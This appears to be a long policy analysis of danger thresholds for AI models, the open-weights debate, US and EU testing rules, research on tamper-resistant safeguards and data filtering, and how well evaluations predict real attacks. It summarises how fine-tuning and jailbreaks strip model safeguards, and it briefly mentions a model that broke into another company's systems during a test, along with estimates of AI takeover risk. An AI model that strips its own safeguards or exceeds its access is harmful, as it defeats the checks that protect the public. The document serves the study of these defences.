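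People mostly defend fixed limits for weapons that could kill thousands or millions. If a developer misjudges how useful a model is for petty fraud, victims lose money and banks improve their checks, but a society can't recover so easily from a pandemic.

### Writing the threshold

OpenAI's policy on dangerous capabilities, the Preparedness Framework, contains a well-known example. In the April 2025 version, a model reaches the "High" level in biology if it can give novices meaningful help creating known biological or chemical threats. A novice is anyone with a basic technical background in a relevant field. OpenAI compares this help with what the novice could have done using the tools available in 2021, before ChatGPT existed.

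That definition specifies an attacker, a goal and a baseline. The fixed date makes the threshold absolute, because a rival's new model doesn't change the tools people had in 2021. It also prevents the slow drift that marginal tests allow. But the definition doesn't specify how much help is "meaningful". If novices succeeded 1% of the time with the tools of 2021 (an invented figure), one tester might object at 3% and another might wait for 10%. The definition also doesn't specify how much time and money the novice has.

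Testers have to infer from proxy evaluations whether a model has crossed a danger limit, and the result is often unclear. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it said it could not rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It applied its stricter safeguards as a precaution.

A developer that treats every unclear case as dangerous will withhold some harmless models, while one that waits for proof of danger will release some dangerous ones. The developer can still release a withheld model later, but it cannot recall the weights once they are published. This favours caution, although the delay keeps people from using the model for good purposes.

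One objection to a fixed limit is that one company's restraint achieves little if attackers can download an equally dangerous model elsewhere. OpenAI partly accepted this in 2025, when it said it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the risk had changed and say so publicly. This exception makes the threshold depend a little on other models.

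### When an open model crosses it

A company can often keep selling a closed model that has crossed a threshold, because its filters and customer checks stay in place. Suppose that novices succeed 1% of the time without the model and 6% of the time with an unguarded copy, and that society will tolerate 2%. If the company's safeguards stop nine attackers in ten from getting any help, the average success rate is

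0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 6% = 1.5%

The service stays within the limit. If the company publishes the weights instead, attackers can run a copy without the filters, and the rate for those who do is 6%. A capability that is acceptable in a service can therefore be unacceptable when the model's weights are published.

A developer that publishes a model's weights has to rely on safeguards inside the model, which attackers can try to remove, and on barriers outside it. For example, companies that sell synthetic DNA can screen orders for dangerous sequences. This screening works whichever model the attacker uses, but the developer doesn't control it. Unless one of these protections is strong, a danger threshold effectively bans publishing any model that crosses it, so arguments about thresholds quickly turn into arguments about open weights in general.

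### The industry letter and Amodei's reply

One such argument began in July 2026, when some American officials were considering restrictions on Chinese open-weight models. On 24 July, a group of technology companies published an open letter, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). It now has more than 200 signatories.

The signatories concede that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", but they oppose banning them. They argue that defenders need models as capable as the attackers', and that outside researchers who can examine the weights can find flaws and build safeguards. They also warn that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure, and that premature restrictions would drive innovation overseas. They want protections that respond to demonstrated harms.

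Amodei replied within days on Anthropic's website. He wrote that his company "has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models" and called models without dangerous capabilities a public good. He said that banning American businesses from using them would protect companies like his from competition but would do nothing about attackers, who are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

He instead asked for mandatory testing of every sufficiently capable model, open or closed and from any country, for cyber, biological and alignment risks before release (alignment is the problem of getting a model to act as people intend). He welcomed proposals to exempt less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities. He said testing would have to be global to work, so China would have to take part. He thought this might be possible because biological weapons threaten China too.

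Both sides have commercial interests. Two days before the letter, Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* reported that closed-model companies stood to gain from closer scrutiny of open models. Critics, including the Trump administration adviser David Sacks, said this could become regulatory capture, in which rules meant for safety protect the largest firms. Nvidia sells the chips that many people use to run open models. OpenAI signed the letter even though it had been warning policymakers about powerful open models.

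The two positions are closer than they seem. The signatories praise rigorous evaluation and red teaming, and Amodei opposes a ban on all open-weight models. However, he doesn't say how dangerous a model must be to fail the test, or what should happen to an open model that fails. A mandatory test with no consequences would only inform people. If failure blocked publication, the rule would ban individual models without banning open weights altogether, and a company could still object that regulators had set the threshold too low.

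### Whether access helps defenders or attackers

On the narrower factual question, the signatories believe that wide access to capable models strengthens defence, while Amodei thinks it at least as likely that attackers will gain more. The answer probably depends on the kind of harm.

In hacking, defenders and attackers look for the same flaws. A defender who finds one first can repair it, and the repair protects everybody who installs it. But if attackers need a week to exploit a flaw and most companies need a month to install the repair, the discovery helps attackers more than defenders for about three weeks. In July, Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, an open model, for defense after closed models had refused to help. This example doesn't show how often attackers benefit from open models, and the signatories cite no data on which side benefits more.

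Defenders might also get capable tools without open weights if companies gave trusted security teams special access to closed models. So the signatories' point about defenders' needs doesn't by itself justify publishing the weights. But companies would have to grant that access before an emergency, which evidently hadn't happened for Hugging Face in July.

Amodei expects the balance between attack and defence to be much worse in biology. He fears that a capable model could help people quickly turn a virus into a weapon with widely available materials, while a defence would take years to deploy even in the best case. His example is Operation Warp Speed, the American programme that accelerated Covid-19 vaccines. It is a fair precedent for the speed of a vaccine response, but he does not measure how much a model would speed up the attacker. Screening DNA orders could also stop some attacks before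 anyone needed a vaccine, so his argument is most persuasive for an outbreak that has already begun.

Fake sexual images, one of the two harms Kapoor and colleagues examined, may be the clearest case of an imbalance, because having the same image generator does almost nothing to help the victim.

Amodei wants to settle these questions with rigorous testing before release, but testing can answer them only in part. Testers can measure how well a model finds software flaws or plans experiments, but not how soon a hospital will update its computers or a government will approve a vaccine. For hacking, researchers could record how quickly defenders repaired flaws and attackers exploited them before and after several open releases. The equivalent record for biology would consist of actual attacks, so developers have to choose a threshold for biological risk on much weaker evidence.

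### Ryan Greenblatt's cost-benefit argument

Even someone who accepts that a model is dangerous may not want to stop its release. In a 2025 essay, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt considered open-weight models that could significantly help amateurs make biological weapons. He estimated that releasing them would cause about 100,000 more expected deaths a year than if only well-guarded closed models had that ability.

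Most of the expected 100,000 deaths a year come from a small chance of an enormous disaster, so the toll in most years would be much lower. Greenblatt put the deaths from Covid-19 at about 30 million, and thought such models would raise the yearly chance of a comparable pandemic by "somewhat more than 0.1%". An increase of exactly 0.1 percentage points would give 30,000 expected deaths a year. Reaching 100,000 would take an increase of about 0.33 points, or some chance of a deadlier pandemic. He called the estimate quite uncertain, partly because it depends on how many reasonably competent bioterrorists there are.

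He valued each death prevented at $1 million to $10 million, which puts the damage at $100 billion to $1 trillion a year. He doubted that the ordinary economic benefits of open release were that large, so he would consider release harmful on those grounds alone.

But Greenblatt also put the chance of an AI takeover at roughly 30%, and expected AI takeover and other causes to kill perhaps 20% of humanity. Researchers outside AI companies can fine-tune an open model however they like, study a version without refusals and examine its internal workings. He thought this research, together with greater public awareness of what AI can do, would reduce the later danger enough to outweigh the deaths from biological attacks.

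His comparison weighs 100,000 deaths against the later loss of 20 percent of today's population, or about 1.6 billion people. A year of open availability would offset the 100,000 deaths if it cut that later toll by only about one part in 16,000. If the later danger were a hundred times smaller, the cut would have to be about one part in 160, which is harder to believe.

A change of one part in 16,000 could as easily be an increase. Greenblatt acknowledges that open weights may also help outsiders make AI more powerful, which he thinks is probably bad. His conclusion therefore depends less on the exact size of the benefit than on whether open models do more for safety research than for the race to build stronger systems. He says he has not fully justified his view on that question.

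He did not campaign for release either. He described it as "a large tax in blood" for an uncertain benefit, and thought a company that released such a model without the approval of a legitimate, impartial body would be acting aggressively. He advised people mainly worried about AI takeover not to spend their effort opposing such releases. He still wanted developers to test for the danger, remove hazardous virology from the training data and press for better DNA screening.

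Greenblatt's threshold is higher. He expected open release to become harmful once models could greatly speed up AI research, perhaps making algorithmic progress 1.5 times as fast, or could copy themselves and survive without human help. He would also see less benefit in open weights if companies gave outside safety researchers better access to closed models, because that would provide much of the research benefit without also giving the models to bioterrorists.

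### The European rules

The European Union's AI Act imposes safety duties on the most capable models, including open ones. It frees publishers of open-source models from some paperwork, but not if the model poses what the Act calls systemic risk. Mougán, Morlock and colleagues (2026) note in *The Science and Practice of Proportionality in AI Risk Evaluations* that since August 2025 the law has required providers of the most advanced general-purpose models to evaluate such risks.

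A voluntary code of practice explains how companies can comply with the Act, which binds them whether or not they sign the code. According to *Beyond the Binary*, the code's basic safety measures apply to both open and closed models. For open weights, the code puts more emphasis on safeguards before release, clear documentation and warnings to companies that build on the model. The French company Mistral, known for its open models, has reportedly committed to the code.

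The code lets a developer do less work on a model that is "similarly safe or safer" compared with a reference model whose risks the developer has assessed as acceptable. The new model must score no higher on relevant capability tests, apart from a negligible margin of error, and the developer must see no new way for it to cause serious harm. The developer can then skip the independent outside evaluation that the code otherwise calls for.

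This resembles a marginal test, but it compares the new model with one that passed, not with whatever attackers can already download, so a competitor's reckless release shouldn't lower the standard. A closed model that was acceptable because of its filters is a poor reference for an open-weight model, which anyone can run without filters, even if both score the same. The drift that marginal tests allow could also return if each new model became the reference for the next.

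### How much testing is proportionate

In European law, the principle of proportionality limits what a regulator may demand. As Mougán and colleagues explain, a measure must be suitable, necessary and balanced. Companies that oppose mandatory tests often say the burden would crush smaller developers, and this principle is a general answer to that objection.

A measure is suitable if it pursues a legitimate aim consistently and has at least some effect. If a regulator wants to know whether an open model could help someone plan a biological attack, counting refusals in the released version would be a poor choice, as OpenAI's results for gpt-oss showed. Testing a fine-tuned copy would suit the aim much better.

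A measure is necessary if every less restrictive alternative would work less well. A regulator could not justify demanding extensive retraining if a simple test that only removed a model's refusals and added a web browser were as informative. Retraining could still be necessary if the simple test missed dangerous models.

Balance means the burden must not clearly outweigh the benefit. A $1 million evaluation adds 0.2% to the cost of a model that took $500 million to train, but 50% to the cost of one that took $2 million. A regulator could require a cheap screening test from every developer and the full evaluation only from those whose models come close to the threshold. Amodei's exemption for less capable models has the same rationale and would address much of the concern about start-ups.

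The principle does not set the threshold. Mougán and colleagues point out that regulators still lack methods for deciding when an evaluation is proportionate, which leaves a lot to regulators' judgement. Too little testing currently looks like a more common problem than too much, since RAND's review found most open-weight developers using none of its recommended approaches.

### The American exemption

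The United States has no equivalent duty. In June 2026, President Trump ordered officials to design a voluntary review in which developers give the government access to advanced models for up to 30 days before wider release. The order concerns hacking ability, which officials measure with a classified benchmark. Even if a developer took part, its model would not have to meet a biological threshold.

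On 4 August, officials privately described the framework to AI companies. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the framework covers only closed-source models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, and states that nothing in it should restrict open models after release. A Reuters report citing two sources, published as CNA's *Trump advisers tell AI firms they will not safety-test open-weight models*, also described the exclusion. Fortune (2026) added that officials had not clearly defined "state-of-the-art" or "national-security risk". The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say* reported that Chinese open models are also exempt.

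The White House did not explain the exemption. Tech Brew guessed that officials saw little point in reviewing safeguards that anyone could remove, and that they hoped to encourage American companies to publish more open models.

Burak Oktenli defends the exemption in the Washington Examiner's *Trump's AI exemption isn't an oversight gap. It's a national security masterstroke* (2026). He argues that people create thousands of variants of an open model, so a federal test of the original could be obsolete within days and still give users a false sense of government approval. He also argues that mandatory tests would lead to licensing, which large companies can afford more easily than small ones, and that China would gain if American releases slowed. He would rather test the systems people actually run, with their tools, passwords and network access.

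Oktenli is right that a refusal score is weak evidence about later variants. But reviewers could retrain the model during the 30 days and estimate what an attacker might get from it, and that estimate would probably stay valid longer. Testing deployed systems works for a bank or a power company that cooperates, but a criminal running a private copy will not submit it for inspection. The government's last good chance to learn about the danger is therefore before publication.

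Mark MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, argues the opposite in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (2026). He points to Meta's Muse Spark 1.1, a closed model that got into another company's systems during a test. Meta planned to publish the weights of the next version, and MacCarthy sees no reason why that business decision should excuse the next version from the same testing. The exemption may even encourage companies to publish a model's weights to avoid review.

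MacCarthy says the government should ban a model that fails the test, whereas Amodei's July reply does not say what should follow a failure. MacCarthy would enforce the ban through sharing platforms such as Hugging Face and the cloud companies that rent out computers. He compares this to gun control, which can improve public safety even though some criminals keep their guns. The comparison works better for a huge model that needs rented servers than for one that runs on a laptop, where a single private copy is enough for misuse. He accepts that the ban would not reach foreign servers, and wants an agreement with China to deal with them.

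The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* offers a position between those of the two men. It proposes giving leading companies legal permission to cooperate on security if they promise regular open-weight releases, each after an independent risk evaluation. Testing would then be a normal step towards publishing, so supporters of open weights might find it easier to accept.

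Open models may not stay exempt. Officials said at the August meeting that they might add them later, according to Mitchell (2026) in *SCOOP*. The following week, PYMNTS's *White House AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models in Risk File* (2026) reported, citing WIRED, that the White House was preparing to include open models once they reached frontier level. *Белый дом готовит проверки открытых ИИ-моделей до релиза* (2026), on the Russian technology site iXBT, gives Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 as examples of that level and stresses that this was only a plan, with no published criteria. Some open models may already be close, since Anthropic has described GLM-5.3's hacking ability as comparable to that of Mythos.

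There seems to have been no public announcement of the change by early December. The framework was still secret on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Later that month, six technology executives, including the heads of Meta and Nvidia, signed an accord with Trump that calls for internal controls and outside auditors. The accord is also voluntary, and Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that it sets no single testing method.

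The American AI Security Act, introduced on 10 November, would go further. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, it would require developers of covered models to give the National Security Agency access before release. The agency would have 30 days, or 60 with an extension, to look for serious cyber, chemical, biological or radiological dangers. Developers would generally have to carry out its recommendations before deployment, unless the government missed its deadline. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reported on 4 December that Democrats, who take control of Congress in 2027, want new limits on AI and may find some Republican support. It also reported that Trump has resisted anything that might hold the industry back.

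## Whether safeguards in the weights raise an attacker's costs

Someone who runs a downloaded model can leave out its filters, so only safeguards inside the weights have a chance of lasting. If undoing them takes more resources than attackers have, a test of the released model is a good guide to what attackers will get, but if anyone with a graphics card can undo them in an afternoon, all that matters is what the model can do without them.

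Tamper resistance is the effort it takes to undo a safeguard when the attacker holds the weights. A fraud ring with $5,000 can afford to remove a safeguard if that costs $100, but not if it costs $50,000 (both prices are invented). But if a richer group pays the $50,000 and 1,000 people download its altered copy, the cost comes to an average of $50 per person.

Researchers have tried to make attacks harder by training models to resist later fine-tuning and by keeping hazardous material out of the training data. A newer approach lets the attacker remove the model's refusals but makes the resulting answers unreliable.

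### Training a model to resist fine-tuning

*Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) introduced TAR (tamper attack resistance), the best-known method of the first kind. The developer first suppresses the model's hazardous knowledge, then repeatedly simulates an attacker who fine-tunes the model to get it back. After each simulated attack, the developer adjusts the original weights so that the next attack will recover less.

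According to the abstract of *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, attackers cannot remove the safeguards "even after hundreds of steps of fine-tuning", where a step is one update to the weights. In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024) cite a stronger claim of up to 5,000 steps, backed by tests against 28 simulated attackers. They retested TAR, the first paper's method, and RepNoise, an earlier defence meant to turn a model's internal response to harmful questions into random noise.

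They first ran the same attacks five times each, with different random seeds. The TAR model started at about 25% on a four-option multiple-choice biology test, the score expected from guessing. In the original evaluation, two of the three attacks had failed completely and the third had raised the score to about 45%. In the new runs, each attack's best attempt raised the score above 60%, close to the model's score before TAR. RepNoise also failed in some runs, leaving the model about as harmful as one with no defence.

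A single run can therefore mislead a tester, since an attacker can try again. Using standard training software and slightly different settings also made the attacks more reliable. Attacking an early version of the TAR model didn't even require fine-tuning, because its score rose from about 25% to over 45% when the testers put the questions in the model's usual chat format. The developers released a second version that fixed this, but it often answered harmless questions such as "What is microbiology?" with nonsense. It scored 5% on a set of school mathematics problems, compared with 74% before TAR. A durability test also has to check what else the defence has damaged, because a developer can make any model safe by ruining its general abilities.

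### What happens when the attacker keeps going

Even a defence that passes a careful test may fail against someone who trains for longer. In *A Few Steps Further*, Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026) applied six defences to four open-weight models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They attacked each defended model by training it on the same 9,000 pairs of harmful requests and answers for three passes, or 3,375 steps. They did this at three learning rates, which control how much each step changes the weights, giving 72 runs on defended models.

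All 72 runs made the model more harmful. The average rise was 0.37 on a scale from 0 to 1 that measures how useful the model's answers to harmful requests are. On Meta's Llama 3.1, at the highest learning rate, the six defended models finished between 0.515 and 0.527, while the undefended one reached 0.528. The defences did not delay the harm much either, since harmfulness usually rose during the first pass through the data, as it did in the undefended models.

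To explain this, Zloczower and colleagues examined fifteen such defences and found that each protects against only a limited range of attacks. Some resist changes to the weights up to a certain size, and others, like TAR, train the model against a short simulated attack. An attacker who keeps training eventually moves the weights outside the region that the developer prepared for. The developer can't respond by training for longer, because the developer has to finish before release and the attacker chooses a training budget afterwards.

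The one partial exception was a defence called VAA, which kept harmfulness below 0.07 throughout on a model called Zephyr. But before any attack, the defended model answered only 43% of general questions correctly, compared with 66% for the ordinary version. With VAA on Alibaba's Qwen3, harmfulness rose to 0.36 at the highest learning rate, while general ability fell from 46% to 26%. An attacker gains little from a model that will answer anything but has become incompetent, so harmfulness alone can overstate an attack's success.

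The experiment used one set of harmful examples and ran each setting only once. Given Qi and colleagues' findings on repeated attempts, these single runs are more likely to understate than overstate what a persistent attacker would achieve.

### Leaving hazardous material out of the training data

The defences above are meant to hide or suppress what a model has already learned. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) instead tried to keep models from learning it. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words), some on ordinary text and some on text without material related to biological threats.

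The filter had two stages. A program first searched every document for terms from a list drawn up from about 24,000 papers on hazardous biology. More than 90% of documents had fewer than two of these terms and were kept. A small language model then classified the rest as documents to keep or discard. The two stages together added less than 1% to the computing needed for training. A stricter version skipped the second stage and discarded every document with two or more of the terms, about 8% of the main training set.

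The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on tests of general knowledge and common sense. On the harder of two tests of threat-related biology, in which a model can't compare the possible answers, the filtered models did no better than guessing. The biology questions were harmless proxies for dangerous knowledge.

The team then attacked the models with 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 305 million tokens of scientific text about biological threats. The filtered models resisted this for more than ten times longer than models with the best safeguards added after training. Even harmless fine-tuning on encyclopedia articles soon undid circuit breaking, a defence that scrambles a model's internal processing of hazardous topics, but it did not give the filtered models the hazardous knowledge they had never learned.

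However, running 10,000 steps is cheap. Each attack took about 17 hours on two powerful processors, which would cost around $140 if each rented for $4 an hour. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that anyone who can run 100 steps can almost certainly run thousands more. They expect good data to be the bigger obstacle. The dataset used in the attack and its accompanying tests cost more than $200,000 to make, and truly dangerous material would probably be harder to assemble. Nobody yet knows how much of it an attacker would need.

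Filtering also fails when the attacker can supply the missing information. The filtered models answered threat-related questions well when the testers included a passage containing the answer. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no combination of defences withstood fine-tuning and supplied passages together. Someone who already has the right passage could read it without the model, so the result is less alarming than it sounds. A model might still help a novice by combining information from fifty papers that the novice couldn't follow, but the test didn't measure this because it supplied one short passage per question.

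The models were also small, weaker than other open models their size, and not trained to hold conversations. The experiment gives good evidence that filtering can work, but a developer of a model twenty times larger would have to repeat it.

### Why halving the biology data changed so little

By contrast, OpenAI's experience with gpt-oss seems to be evidence against filtering. OpenAI halved several biology datasets in the model's training data, yet gpt-oss did not perform worse than o4-mini, which had no such cut. Wallace and colleagues had expected gpt-oss to do worse, and had trained o4-mini to stop refusing so that refusals wouldn't distort the comparison. They concluded that the filtering had not brought easy gains.

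But halving a dataset is very different from removing a topic. Suppose a fact appears in 20 documents. Discarding half of all documents at random would leave about 10 copies, and the chance of losing all 20 is about one in a million. A filter that finds each copy with 99% reliability would remove all 20 about four times in five. A model trained on 10 copies may recall the fact nearly as well as one trained on 20, but a model can't learn it from documents that were removed before training.

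OpenAI also filtered out hazardous material, reusing filters from an earlier model, GPT-4o. The comparison with o4-mini doesn't show how well the filtering worked, because the stated difference between the two models was the halving. They may also have differed in other ways, whereas O'Brien's team compared models with the same design and amount of training. The size of gpt-oss may matter too, since a larger model might learn more from the few documents that a filter misses, but neither study tested this.

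Thorough filtering can keep specific knowledge out of a small model, but moderate filtering can leave a large model's biology scores unchanged. A developer who reports filtering its training data should therefore say how much hazardous material remained. O'Brien and colleagues complain that several leading developers mention filtering without saying what they removed or how they checked that it worked.

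### Compartments for dangerous knowledge

Filtering also withholds the removed knowledge from people with good reasons to use it, such as vaccine researchers. A developer could train a complete model for them and a filtered one for everyone else, but training a large model twice is extremely expensive. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), from Anthropic and the software company AE Studio, propose a cheaper method called GRAM in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*.

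GRAM adds a separate compartment to the model for each category of sensitive knowledge. When training text belongs to one of those categories, only that category's compartment learns from it. The developer can later switch off or remove the compartment. AE Studio reports that one model trained this way can approximate several models that each had a different category filtered out of their training data, and that this held for models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters.

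In his July reply to the open letter, published on Anthropic's website, Amodei mentioned this work as a promising way to make open-weight models safer. For that, a developer would have to delete the sensitive compartments before publishing, since an attacker could turn on any that were merely switched off. The remaining model should have similar strengths and weaknesses to a filtered model, but only if hardly any of the sensitive knowledge had leaked into the rest of it. Testers would have to check for leaks by trying to retrain the model. The research is at an early stage, and Anthropic says it has not used GRAM in any production models and may never do so.

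### Why filtering suits biology better than hacking

Other researchers have filtered toxic and generally harmful text out of training data with much less success, and some of the resulting models were even easier to jailbreak. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge found in a small share of documents, but not for general tendencies such as rudeness or a willingness to comply.

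The filtering experiments covered only biology, but the same reasoning suggests that filtering would work less well for hacking. Much of what a hacker needs to know about networks, programming languages and common mistakes is also what an ordinary programmer needs. A filter strict enough to remove that knowledge would ruin the model as a coding assistant, which is what many customers want it for. Removing only descriptions of attacks would leave most of the underlying skill in place.

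An attacker could also replace filtered training data more easily for hacking than for biology. The attacker can run a model against a deliberately vulnerable program and see within seconds whether it got in, so they can produce new training data automatically. In biology, checking a model's answer requires an experiment or an expert. Filtering might still remove some specialised hacking knowledge, but developers should not assume that the results for biology carry over.

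### Spoiling the answers

Developers can instead assume that attackers will remove the refusals. Russinovich (2026), in *Fool's Gold*, trained models to behave normally until someone edits out their refusals, and then to answer dangerous questions confidently but with a critical detail wrong. The developer simulates the attack during training and rewards false answers only in the attacked state. Separate training preserves the released version's refusals and ordinary answers.

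Russinovich tested this defence on eight models with questions about chemical and biological hazards, and seven met the targets he had set in advance. After an attack, those seven models gave answers with a flaw that would make the procedure fail 51% to 90% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 2% to 45% for attacked, undefended models. The 45% was for gpt-oss-20b, which made so many mistakes without the defence that the defence could add fewer.

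The attacker has to find out which answers are right. If nine answers in ten are wrong and each takes a month of laboratory work to check, finding a right one by checking them one at a time would take ten months on average. If half are wrong, it would take two. The defence hinders an attacker most where mistakes are slow and expensive to discover, so it looks better suited to biology than to hacking.

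Attackers may have easier ways to check a model's answers. Russinovich combined 64 answers to each question by taking the most common value for every detail. This gave him a fully usable procedure for 2 of 24 questions with the defended Qwen3-14B, compared with 18 with the undefended version, but for 15 of 24 with the defended Qwen3.5-27B. Reliable information from elsewhere also helps attackers. After the defended Qwen3-14B was trained on another model's answers to hazardous questions, its rate of fatally flawed answers fell from 83% to 30%.

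Fool's Gold has two larger gaps. It does nothing against jailbreaks, which leave the weights unchanged, so an attacker who jailbreaks the released version gets answers as accurate as they would be without the defense. It also works only if the original weights never become public, because an attacker who has them can use them instead of the defended copy, so it can't protect models that developers have already published.

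The false answers could themselves cause harm. In Russinovich's own audit, 6.9% of the defended models' answers might have made the procedure more hazardous, compared with 1.3% of the naturally flawed answers from undefended models. Someone who downloads an altered copy for innocent reasons may also believe its false answers.

This kind of defence can also mislead testers. One of the benchmarks Russinovich used checks whether an answer contains the expected elements. When he put errors into 24 high-scoring answers, none lost points. A tester who counted compliant answers would see no benefit from the defence, and one who counted only flawed answers would miss that an attacker could still piece together a correct procedure from many of them.

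### What a durability claim has to state

Safe makers have dealt with a similar problem, and Qi and colleagues give the example of the TL-15 rating, which certifies that a safe can withstand an expert with common burglary tools for 15 minutes. The rating doesn't guarantee that the safe can't be opened, but a buyer can judge whether 15 minutes is enough for the police to arrive.

A comparable claim for a model needs to state the attacker's budget, because a defence can hold for 500 steps and fail at 3,000. It also needs to describe the attacker's data, because filtered models withstood 305 million tokens of scientific text but answered correctly when given the right passage. It needs to report the number of runs and the best result among them, since an attacker keeps only the best copy. Finally, it needs to include the model's general ability before and after the attack, to show whether the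 developer or the attacker damaged the model.

With those details, a tester can look for the cost at which the defence fails. Let H(c) be how harmful the model is after an attack that costs c, and G(c) its general ability. If h is the harmfulness that would matter and g the least ability an attacker could use, the cost of failure is

c* = the lowest c for which H(c) ≥ h and G(c) ≥ g

The cost should include failed attempts. If each attempt costs $200 and one in five works, the attacker should expect to spend $1,000.

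Measured this way, the two largest fine-tuning experiments on defended models look quite different:

| | O'Brien and colleagues | Zloczower and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Defence | Filtered training data | Six kinds of added training |
| Longest attack | 10,000 steps | 3,375 steps |
| Attacker's data | 305 million tokens of scientific text | 9,000 harmful requests with answers |
| Runs | Four per model | One per setting |
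| General ability | No loss seen from filtering | Measured throughout the attack |
| Failure | Not reached by fine-tuning alone | Usually began in the first pass through the data |

The columns can't be compared directly, because one attack tried to teach the model missing facts and the other tried to make it willing to answer. An attacker who wants help with a biological weapon needs a model that knows the facts and will share them, so a filtered model that has lost its refusals may still be of little use. For fraud or harassment, the attacker mostly lacks a willing model, so the right-hand column is more relevant.

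If testers break a safeguard for $40,000, then breaking it costs at most $40,000. A failed attack sets no such upper limit, so developers should keep attacking a safeguard until it breaks, and publish the cost. Casper and colleagues say that little infrastructure exists for such tests, and warn that without such tests developers may be tempted to add superficial safeguards that look good in an evaluation.

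Even safeguards that are very hard to defeat do little to reduce the immediate danger if attackers can download an equally capable model without them. Careful filtering by one developer therefore helps most when the developers of similar models do the same.

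## Whether test scores predict real attacks

Whether testers count refusals, retrain a model or try to break its safeguards, they usually get a score on a task that is safe to run. The score matters only if higher scores mean that more attacks would succeed. Nobody can check this directly for the worst harms, because testers can't ask volunteers to try to build a biological weapon and then compare the volunteers' success with their quiz scores.

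### From a score to a harm

An attacker has to get through several stages before doing any harm. They need relevant knowledge, a workable plan, and materials or, in hacking, a way into the target's network. Then they have to carry out the plan without anyone noticing in time to stop them.

Suppose, for illustration, that an attacker's chances of getting through these five stages are 90%, 60%, 20%, 10% and 50%, each counted only if the earlier stages have worked. The whole attack then succeeds with a chance of

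0.9 × 0.6 × 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.54%

A model that gave the attacker perfect knowledge would raise the chance of a successful attack to only 0.6%, whereas one that doubled the chance of carrying out the plan would raise it to 1.08%. Knowledge is the easiest stage to test, since it takes only a set of questions, but in this example it is also where a model can help least. A model that improved every stage by a tenth would raise the total chance by about 61%, and tests of single stages could easily miss such small gains.

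A proxy evaluation usually covers one stage, or part of one:

| Stage | Typical proxy | What a high score leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Multiple-choice or written questions | Whether the attacker knows what to ask and can spot a wrong answer |
| Planning | Experts grade a written plan | Whether the plan would survive contact with a real place |
| Materials or access | Often none, because testers supply them | Whether the attacker would ever get this far |
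| Execution | Laboratory exercises, simulated networks | Whether the attacker could do it without the testers' simplifications |
| Avoiding detection | Often none | Whether anyone would stop the attack |

If an attack does require the tested skill, an attacker whose model scores low still has to find that skill elsewhere. A high-scoring model removes that obstacle, but the attacker still faces the others.

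### Plans that nobody carried out

In 2026, investigators from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) got attack plans from ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok in under 12 hours, according to Forbes BiH's *ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini i Grok za manje od 12 sati osmislili izvedive*. Two chatbots produced plans for attacks on parts of the electricity grid, and two produced plans for mass-casualty bombings. Experts judged the plans mostly feasible.

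GAO also acknowledged that some plans had serious flaws, such as inaccurate maps, hard-to-reach targets and methods that would do little damage. An attacker who trusted one of those plans might have failed because of it. The article describes no comparison group that planned attacks without a chatbot, so the exercise can't show uplift. Still, GAO believes AI can cut months of research to hours.

Tests of knowledge have a similar gap. Tech Against Terrorism has followed its pilot with a benchmark of more than 130 models, and CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations* reports that three in five failed it. One complete, specific answer about a mass-casualty subject is enough for a model to fail. The organisation says a failing score shows that a model supplied the requested content, but not that anyone could use it. Apart from one extremist chatbot, it found no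 evidence that terrorists or extremist groups were using the models. That finding presumably concerns the models it tested, since it has also documented more than 30 public cases in which AI of some kind assisted with terrorism or mass violence.

CBS News reports that a researcher at the security firm Mindgard spent a week jailbreaking Kimi 2.6, an open-weight model, and got it to give instructions for bombs and chemical weapons. The article mentions no check on whether the instructions would work. Mindgard showed that the model's refusals were weak, but a reader can't infer from the transcript how much the model would help an attacker.

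### Novices in a real laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial that provides the best public evidence on execution in biology. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience spent up to 39 four-hour sessions in a working laboratory. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the companies' safety classifiers switched off, and the other 76 to use the internet without AI.

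The participants attempted five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. The study used a harmless virus. Nobody taught the participants the techniques or gave them a protocol, and they had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks, which were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus.

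Four people with AI did so (5.2%), and five without it (6.6%). That is an uplift of −1.4 percentage points under the definition used for open-weight models, but a gap of one person is no evidence that AI made things worse. A negative effect is still possible, because a novice may not recognise bad advice that an expert could ignore.

AI seemed to help more with the easier parts. In the AI group, 68.8% of participants completed the cell-growing task, compared with 55.3% in the other group, but this difference fell just short of statistical significance. The AI group also finished the task about six days sooner. It was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Assembling DNA went less well, because the models often gave participants incorrect sequences and recommended the wrong materials.

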